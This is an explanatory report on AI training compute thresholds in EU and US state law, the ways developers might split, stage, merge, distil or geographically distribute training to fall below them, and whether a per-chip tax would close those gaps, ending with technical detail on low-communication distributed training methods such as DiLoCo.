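# Splitting AI training to stay below compute thresholds, and whether a per-chip tax closes the gap

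## What is a compute threshold, and what is a per-chip tax?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Most of those duties don't apply if training took less. A per-chip tax is a charge on each AI chip when somebody makes, imports or sells it, regardless of how the chip is used afterwards.

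The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all written compute thresholds into law, while a per-chip tax is still only a proposal. One argument for the tax is that developers might avoid the duties attached to a threshold by splitting a large training run into parts that each stay below it. According to this argument, splitting a run does not change the number of chips it needs, so it would not reduce the tax.

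### Two ways to count a training run

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers such as 3.14. Training a large model takes so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten; 10^26 is a 1 with 26 zeros after it. This total is different from the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second, though the two are easy to confuse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has covered. FLOP per second is then the reading on the speedometer.

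A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word, and it stores what it has learned in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For most such models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and that uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works out how to change every parameter so that the next prediction is better, which costs roughly twice as much, or 4 FLOP more. (The rule leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other. And some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case N has to be the number switched on.)

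In 2024, Meta gave figures for its Llama 3.1 405B that were close to 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. With those round figures, training compute comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well over the European threshold of 10^25 and a little more than a third of the 10^26 threshold that the American states use.

The second way to count is to multiply the number of chips by the maximum speed of each, the utilisation and the running time. Utilisation is the share of the maximum speed that the run achieves; 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic), reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. So 16,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would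 finish training the model above in about 65 days. They would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The two methods suit different people. A developer knows N and D before training begins. An outsider may know neither, but cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and the journal article suggests that regulators could use those records to estimate the total. Neither method is exact. If one engineer assumes 35% utilisation and another assumes 45%, their totals for the same chip-hours differ by more than a quarter, which is enough to move a run near the threshold from one side to the other. The industry does not yet have a standard for measuring, auditing and reporting these figures.

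### Why lawmakers count computation at all

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and they use training compute as a proxy for these capabilities. The link between compute and capability is empirical. When developers increase compute together with data and parameters, the model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less predictably and sometimes in jumps.

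Regulators can also test a model's abilities directly, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats such tests as a complement to thresholds. Tests are awkward as a first filter because there is no standard set of them, two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions, and a developer could train a model to score low on purpose. They also come after the developer has spent most of the money. A compute figure is available in advance, a third party can check it afterwards, and a developer who uses less compute will usually get a worse model. New York's law depends on knowing the figure in advance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "frontier developer" to include anyone who has started to train a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so the duties can apply before the run ends.

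Compute thresholds are also attractive because large training runs are expensive. On the H100 figures above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A threshold at that level therefore doesn't affect universities and small companies, so they don't need a written exemption.

Training compute is a crude stand-in for a model's capabilities and risks. Improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase, while using far less computation. Estimates in the journal article also put the gain from better algorithms at the equivalent of doubling compute about every nine months, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. As chips get cheaper, though, more developers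 can afford to cross the threshold. AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little computation by the standards of large language models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk too. The journal article recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

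### The lines now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first working threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted its AI Act, and California's governor had vetoed a first state bill, SB 1047. California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and two more states followed.

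| Law | Line for one model | When duties begin | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | in force |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure filing; 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audits | enacted |

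The three states' laws are similar by design, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their shared template. New York's legislature first passed a version with two tests, more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost of over $100 million, and later dropped the cost test to match California, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts. All three states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by using integer arithmetic. All four laws count more than the main training run, but they differ in what else they include.

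The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. A general-purpose model that crosses it is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and can change the threshold. The American state laws make the number part of the definition, so they don't cover a foundation model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Economists call such a threshold a notch, meaning a point where a small increase in an activity brings a jump in legal obligations. Notches give people a reason to stop just below the threshold, or to make it look as if they had.

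How much reason a developer has to stay below a threshold depends on the rules that apply above it. In New York, any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a large developer breaks these rules, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit for the same class of large developers. These burdens are real but look small next to a training run that costs over $100 million, and a company seems unlikely to accept a slower or worse run just to avoid them. The incentive would be stronger under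 some of the proposals that the journal article surveys, which would require a government permit above a certain amount of compute or ban larger runs almost entirely.

All of these thresholds apply to a model. A cluster threshold applies to a computing installation and is measured in operations per second. Executive Order 14110 also included one of these. It told companies to report any cluster in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40% utilisation. The 16,000-chip installation above falls far short of the cluster threshold, yet it can train a model over the 10^26 threshold in six months. A company that spread 100,000 chips over four distant sites would have had no single cluster to report, even though training its model would have used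 the same number of operations.

### Taxing the chip, and taxing everything else

A per-chip tax is an excise, a tax on a particular good. It could be a flat sum, a share of the price or an amount scaled to the chip's speed. Its defining feature is that it is due when the chip is made, imported or sold, before anyone has decided whether the chip will train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or sit in a warehouse.

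Congress has seen many AI tax proposals in 2026, but most would tax something other than chips. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) already described a range from taxes on tokens to an excise on the energy that data centres use. Three measures from August show the main types, and Leddy details each in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity in data centres above a threshold of 1 megawatt of power capacity, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Because this is a tax on use, the tax on an H100's own power, which is at most 700 watts, would be about $61 if the chip ran flat out all year and nothing if it stayed switched off. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States,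 so a company's tax would depend on what its customers pay. Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 would tax tokens at a rate tied to the unemployment rate, and the proceeds would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Apparently, no legislature has enacted or considered a true per-chip excise. The broadest catalogue of AI taxes is Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), written for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University. Only two of its 34 entries concern chips, one a tax on computer equipment and the other a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A tariff on every imported accelerator would come close to a per-chip tax in a country that imports most of them, but the 25% duty that the United States introduced in January 2026 exempts chips for domestic data centres, as Jacobs explains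 in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. A bill in a state or foreign legislature could be missing from these sources. Unless one is, the per-chip tax has no legislative text, so anyone assessing it has to assume a rate, a list of taxable chips and exemptions.

A threshold and a per-chip tax also have different purposes. A threshold is meant to single out particular models for attention, while the sponsors of the 2026 bills mostly want to raise revenue or help people who lose their jobs. A per-chip tax would raise the price of computation for everyone without giving the government any information about what a particular developer is training, so even a tax that nobody could avoid would not identify the models that a threshold is meant to catch.

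### Four routes under the line

A developer might try to stay below a threshold and still get the model it wants in four main ways. It could train one model at several distant sites at once, so that no single site does much of the computation. It could train in stages that each use a modest amount of computation, perhaps with a different company responsible for each. It could start from an existing model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further, usually with far less computation than it took to make) or by distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs). Or it could move the work to a country whose law sets no threshold. The journal article anticipates several of these methods. It mentions structuring (cutting an activity into parts that each stay below a legal limit) and outsourcing, and it notes that data centres could move to less regulated jurisdictions because customers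 can use them from anywhere.

Avoiding a compute threshold is legal, but evading it is not. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a duty never arises. For example, a developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP because the threshold is 10^26. The legislature has little reason to object, since it chose the number. Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach, as when a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

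Structuring can be avoidance or evasion, depending on how the legislature has written the rule. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid that report, even when the money was legally obtained. A developer who splits a training run and doesn't disclose the total is evading a compute law that adds the parts together, but only avoiding one that counts each part separately. Similarly, a company that buys fewer chips because of a per-chip tax is avoiding the tax, while one that smuggles chips in is evading it.

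## Which computation does the law count towards a threshold?

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. The first stage trains the model from scratch, the second continues on newer data, and the third is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. No single stage reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Now suppose three unrelated companies, A, B and C, do one stage each. B starts from the model A released, and C starts from B's. The finished model is the same and took the same number of operations.

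Whether anyone has legal duties in these two cases depends on a few definitions. A law can count all the computation used to make a model towards a threshold, or only the computation that one company carried out. The American statutes mix the two approaches, which causes most of the gaps.

### One developer, three stages

The American texts clearly count all the computation a single developer uses to train and modify a model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, defines a frontier model by the computing used for the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says this definition comes almost word for word from California's SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's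 *California’s SB 53* describes the Californian total as cumulative. The Illinois General Assembly used the same wording in SB 315. In all three states, the developer in the example has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is over the threshold.

A developer can't reset the count by renaming each stage's model, because the definition covers modifications to a "preceding foundation model". Waiting between stages doesn't reset it either, since the definition has no time limit. The definition also doesn't mention buildings or clusters, so a developer who trains at four sites at once has to add up the compute from all four. The word "material" leaves some room for small adjustments, but 4 × 10^25 operations can't plausibly be called a small adjustment.

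The developer's plans affect when the duties start. A New York developer that intends all three stages from the start is a frontier developer as soon as the first one begins. If it planned only two stages and later decided on a third, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision. Without the intention test, the duties would start only halfway through the third stage, when the running total passes 10^26.

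In the European Union, the first stage alone is four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so splitting the run this way doesn't avoid the threshold. Dividing every figure by ten gives a fairer test of the European rule, with three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that word broadly. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider (the company that puts the model on the market), or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. The computation from all three stages is therefore added together, and the Commission presumes that the model carries systemic risk.

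A provider has to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use. A provider that crosses the threshold by adding a third stage a year after release still has to notify the Commission.

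The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider who relies on a narrower reading is taking a risk.

### What the European total includes

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, not only the training stages. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded data is included too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

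Several things stay out of the total:

- tests and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), because they don't make the model more capable
- failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of the parent model in distillation

The last exclusion is large. If the parent is Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generating a trillion tokens of private training text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The student's total under the European rules is therefore about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, although the parent was well over it. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept the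 best trillion, the generation alone would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is most of the way to the threshold.

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25, though it must document its assumptions. Training in lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the count, because every operation counts equally whatever its precision.

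### Three unrelated companies

The result under American law is different for A, B and C. New York defines a frontier *model* by the total computing power used for it, but a frontier *developer* must have trained such a model, or begun to, and must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Each of the three companies used only 4 × 10^25 operations, so none has met that last condition.

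C's finished model may not be a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. On a narrow reading, that covers only A's stage and C's own, because B is a different developer. The total is then 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. On a broad reading, the list of inclusions is only a minimum, so the model "was trained" with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. Even then, C wouldn't be a frontier developer, because it doesn't meet the separate condition about its own computing, so the frontier model would have no frontier developer.

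A regulator could reply that a company building on another's model "uses" the computing power that went into it. That reading seems strained, though Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. New York modelled its definitions on California's, so the result there should be the same.

Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of the threshold. That could mean C's own computing or all the computing that went into the model, so the regulator could more easily argue that C is covered.

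An earlier draft of the Illinois bill did deal with successive developers. One sentence excused the original developer when an unaffiliated person made a modified version, and another treated that person as a frontier developer if they met the definition for the new version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, proposed striking both sentences, and the engrossed bill doesn't contain them. I doubt that deleting them changes much for C, because they didn't settle whether the computing done by earlier companies counts towards a modifier's total.

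New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include a joint venture, a syndicate or a "group of persons acting in concert". Three companies that agreed in advance to take one stage of training each could therefore count as one person who used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the regulator would need to find evidence of the agreement.

The same words matter for corporate groups. Suppose A, B and C are subsidiaries of one parent. All three states define an "affiliate" by common control (Counsel Stack reproduces California's version), but New York and Illinois use the term only in the revenue test. A group therefore can't escape the heavier duties for large developers by putting its model in a small subsidiary, but no sentence adds the subsidiaries' computing together. In practice, a parent that directs them through three stages of one project would struggle to deny that they acted in concert,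 so the gap for separate legal entities is narrower than the statutes' wording suggests.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union has an explicit rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation.

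In the original example, A's model carries systemic risk from the start. B adds as much computation as A used, and C adds half of what A and B used together. Each addition is more than a third of the computation used before it, so B and C also become providers of models with systemic risk, and splitting the training exempts none of the three companies.

With the smaller stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, B and C become providers for the same reason, but only C's model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines require a provider who starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) to include the computation that produced them, so C's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines contain no such example, but this is the natural reading of their combined rules.

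Modifications that use at most a third of the original model's compute can leave a gap. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company B adds 2.9 × 10^24, about 32% of the original. The new version's total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But A doesn't have to count an unrelated company's compute, and B isn't a provider under the one-third test, so neither has systemic-risk duties. Further companies could repeat the step. If "original" means the version that each company starts from, each step can multiply the total by up to 4/3, and three steps by up to about 2.4. The test is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities warrant it, but it would have to notice the model first.

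If B can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computation A used, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third test. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For A's model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, B would become a provider after using 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If B knew the true figure, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times higher.

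The fallback determines who is a provider, but not whether the new model crosses 10^25 FLOP. B still needs A's compute figure to work that out. The AI Act requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, which are the easiest for strangers to modify. B can read the number of parameters from the files it downloads, but it may have to guess the number of training tokens.

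The results for the original example, with stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, are as follows.

| Law | One developer | Three unrelated companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over the threshold in the first stage | all three are over |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | over, at 1.2 × 10^26 | model's total open to argument; no company reaches 10^26 itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | over, at 1.2 × 10^26 | model's total open to argument; C's position unclear |

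### Merged and distilled models

Developers can also train several models separately and then merge them, for example by averaging their weights. The merging itself takes very little computation. In 2024, Harned identified merging as a difficulty for thresholds in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

The European guidelines now count the computation behind all the weights that go into a merged model, so merging three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each produces one of 1.2 × 10^25. This works well when one provider trained all three. The guidelines don't settle who the provider is when an outsider merges three models that other companies released. The outsider's own computation is close to zero, far less than a third of what was used to train any of the three, unless the computation behind the second and third models counts as part of the modification to the first.

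The American definitions fit merged models poorly because they refer to "the original training run", and a merged model has several. If one developer trained every part, a court might well add the runs together, because the finished weights came from all of them. The condition about the developer's own computing would again be an obstacle to adding them when an outsider merges other companies' models.

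A developer can also combine models without merging their weights. Harned describes a "mixture of agents", in which several models receive one another's answers before the system gives a final one. One such system, built from six openly available models, beat GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on an automated test of chatbot answers. Each model keeps its own training compute total, and none of these counting rules clearly adds the totals together.

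New York has moved towards a narrower rule on distillation. According to Alston & Bird, the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed this provision and the $100 million cost test. SB 315 has no cost or distillation condition either. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still attributes the $100 million condition to New York, but the amended RAISE Act doesn't contain it.

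Dropping the cost test widened the law slightly, since a developer can no longer escape it by training cheaply, but dropping the distillation test narrowed it. A student model trained from scratch on a parent's outputs isn't obviously a modification of the parent, so its compute count probably starts at zero. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of the parent, but it may not owe a transparency report for the student. An unrelated company that trains on the parent's outputs may have no duties under the law.

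### The rescinded order and the single data centre

Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, is the only American rule under which the physical layout of a training run mattered. Its model threshold applied wherever the model was trained, but its cluster threshold covered only machines in a single data centre connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

One provision combined the two. As Harned notes, the order treated a model as capable of aiding malicious cyber activity only if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster of that kind. On its wording, a developer could have avoided this provision by dividing one run among several smaller sites. The order also had no detailed rule for adding up computation across stages or successive developers, so the example of A, B and C would have been at least as uncertain as under the state laws.

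Drafters had noticed the weakness by 2024. The version of SB 1047 that Harned discusses used the same network and speed figures but didn't require the machines to be in a single data centre. The current federal scheme has no counting rule to compare. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Trump administration's order on a voluntary regime for frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure.

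### Closing the gaps by redrafting

A single developer gains nothing under current laws by dividing a run among sites or stages. Hiring contractors shouldn't help either, because the European rule covers work on the provider's behalf and the New York and Illinois rules cover people who act in concert. The remaining gap mostly involves companies that train a model one after another without an agreement, along with merged models, distilled models and base models whose training compute nobody has published.

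Legislatures could easily close some of these gaps. New York and Illinois already count a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates", and they could apply the same words to its computing, which would remove any argument about subsidiaries. A general anti-avoidance clause could go further and treat separate stages as one run whenever a main purpose of separating them was to stay below the threshold, much like the rule against splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting.

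Neither change would cover A, B and C if they really are strangers. C found a useful model and trained it further, as thousands of companies do for ordinary commercial reasons, and did not split a training run. To cover C, the law would have to count A's and B's computation towards C's total. A simple rule of that kind would be far too broad, because a small firm that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an openly released frontier model would then count as a frontier developer.

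The sensible fix is to count inherited compute but also require a minimum contribution from the developer. The European one-third test sets one such minimum, and SB 1047, which was vetoed, set another. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records that the final bill covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That clause wouldn't have covered C's model either, because neither A's nor B's model was covered. If a legislature kept the 3 × 10^25 minimum but counted inherited compute towards the 10^26 threshold, C, with 4 × 10^25 operations of its own and 1.2 × 10^26 in total, would be a frontier developer, and the small firm would not.

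Such a rule would need reliable training compute figures for base models. A legislature could require developers to publish this figure for any model they release, or copy the European fallback for cases where it is unknown. The publication requirement would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer, so a fallback seems necessary even if publication is required.

Some of this can happen without a scandal. The European Commission can revise its guidelines and adjust the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York gave its new office broad power to make rules, but an office normally can't change a definition in a statute.

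Distillation will be the hardest gap to close through legal drafting. A legislature can write a rule for it, as New York did in a clause since repealed, and such a rule is workable when a company trains directly on the outputs of a known parent model. But AI-generated text is now spread across the public web, and a developer who collects web pages will train on some of it without knowing which model wrote it. The Commission excluded publicly accessible synthetic data from its count for much the same reason.

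## Can one model be trained across many sites, and at what cost?

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the compute counted under current laws, but it could help a developer if the threshold applied to each cluster or if the developer hid some of the sites. Either way, the developer has to train one model well across sites that may be hundreds of kilometres apart.

Training across many sites happens in two settings. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant sites, usually over private fibre. In decentralised training, many parties contribute hardware without a central owner, usually over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of both, draws a similar distinction. Other writers often call both "decentralised", which is confusing because a private fibre link can carry thousands of times more data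 than an office internet connection.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to divide training among sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The coordinator divides a batch of training text among the sites.
2. Each site works out, from its share of the text, how to change every parameter so that the model predicts better. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter.
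3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy, so all the copies are identical again.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so splitting the batch doesn't make the model worse. The third step is difficult because the sites have to exchange a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, hundreds of thousands of times.

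Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, using four sites with 4,000 H100s each. The run takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold, and lasts about 18 days at 40% utilisation. If each batch has 60 million tokens, close to the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, the run has about 283,000 steps of 5.6 seconds each.

At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 1.6 terabits. If the sites pass their gradients around a ring, each link carries up to that much in each direction at every step. To keep the delay to 5% of the computing time, the exchange has to finish in 0.28 seconds, which requires a link of about 5.7 terabits per second. The developer can use a slower link by sending parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest. If the exchange could overlap with the whole step, about 290 gigabits per second would be enough.

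Slower connections make the run impractical. On a 10-gigabit office line, each exchange would take 160 seconds and the 18-day run would last about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, each exchange would take more than seven hours and the run would last over two centuries.

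### Large developers already do this

Private fibre makes ordinary data parallelism possible over long distances. The largest companies have a good reason to use it because they struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Several smaller sites, each near a power plant with spare capacity, can be easier to arrange than one large site.

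Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a wide-area network so that its AI data centres in different regions can train models together. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. SemiAnalysis describes two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska, where Google has several large data centres close together. Training one model at several sites is therefore normal, and regulators shouldn't treat it as a sign of avoidance.

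To see how far the approach could go, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across data centres near 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 100 times as much as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest run at the time. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so each exchange would involve more than a petabit (1,000 terabits) of data.

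Each link would need 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. The network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches), compared with about $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and a full exchange of data takes about 220 milliseconds, compared with about 5 seconds of computing per step. The run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site, with no loss of quality.

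Nobody has built this network, and the result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI assumed batches of 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from much smaller experiments. With DeepSeek-V3's maximum of 63 million tokens, the developer would have to complete a training step every 0.27 seconds to finish in 100 days. Since 5% of that is less than the 24 milliseconds light needs to travel between the sites, no amount of bandwidth could meet the 5% target unless the exchange overlapped with computing. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt and to spread out when they need more than 10 gigawatts, partly because long links add engineering work and more things that can fail.

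New fibre is harder to justify for a smaller developer. Laying cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre on Epoch AI's figures, so 1,000 km would cost $53 million. Renting the chips for the 100-billion-parameter run would cost only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Laying a cable for that one run would make no sense, though a developer might lease capacity on an existing cable or use a new one for many runs.

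Splitting a very large run can also leave each site above the thresholds. In the 10-gigawatt design, each site would on average do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 20 times the American threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's figures. A run of that size would have to be split equally across at least six sites to keep each one below 10^26 FLOP, and across more than 50 to keep each below 10^25.

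### DiLoCo: exchange less often

Low-communication training avoids the need for very fast links by letting the sites work separately for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure:

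1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others. The program that makes these ordinary changes to the weights is the inner optimiser.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, which summarises everything the site learned in those H steps.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
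5. A second program, the outer optimiser, uses this average to update the shared model. Every site then receives the updated weights and begins another round.

In symbols, if θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θₘ is site m's copy at the end, the averaged pseudo-gradient for M sites is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 2.00, and four sites train separately and finish with 1.90, 1.94, 1.88 and 1.96. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.04, which average 0.08. If the outer optimiser simply subtracts this average, the new weight is 1.92, which is also the average of the four results. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this worked much better than plain averaging.

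But the copies drift apart between exchanges. Site 2 computes its tenth step without the updates from site 1's first nine, so the resulting model differs from one trained at a single large site and may be worse.

With H = 100, the sites in the 100-billion-parameter example would exchange data about every nine minutes rather than every 5.6 seconds, and total traffic would fall by a factor of 100. But if all the data still has to move at once, within 5% of the computing time, the link would need to carry about 57 gigabits per second for 28 seconds, then sit idle for nine minutes.

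Charles and colleagues simulated the same problem for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed a link of about 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 34 with H = 100 and 13 with H = 300. These savings are large, but much smaller than the reduction in total traffic.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads the traffic more evenly by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times while the chips keep training. When an averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, the site merges it into its weights. The method also rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits. In the example, the sites would then send 0.4 terabits every nine minutes, or about 0.7 gigabits per second on average, which an ordinary business connection can handle.

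All the sites still have to keep pace, so one broken machine can hold up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each site, or "learner", trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. That program collects a fragment of the model from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the rest continue, and it catches up when it returns.

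The Google team tested this on a 5-billion-parameter model with a trillion training tokens and eight learners. They simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. With Decoupled DiLoCo, 88% of available chip time went to useful training, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could drop failed machines and continue. Average scores on text tests were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7.

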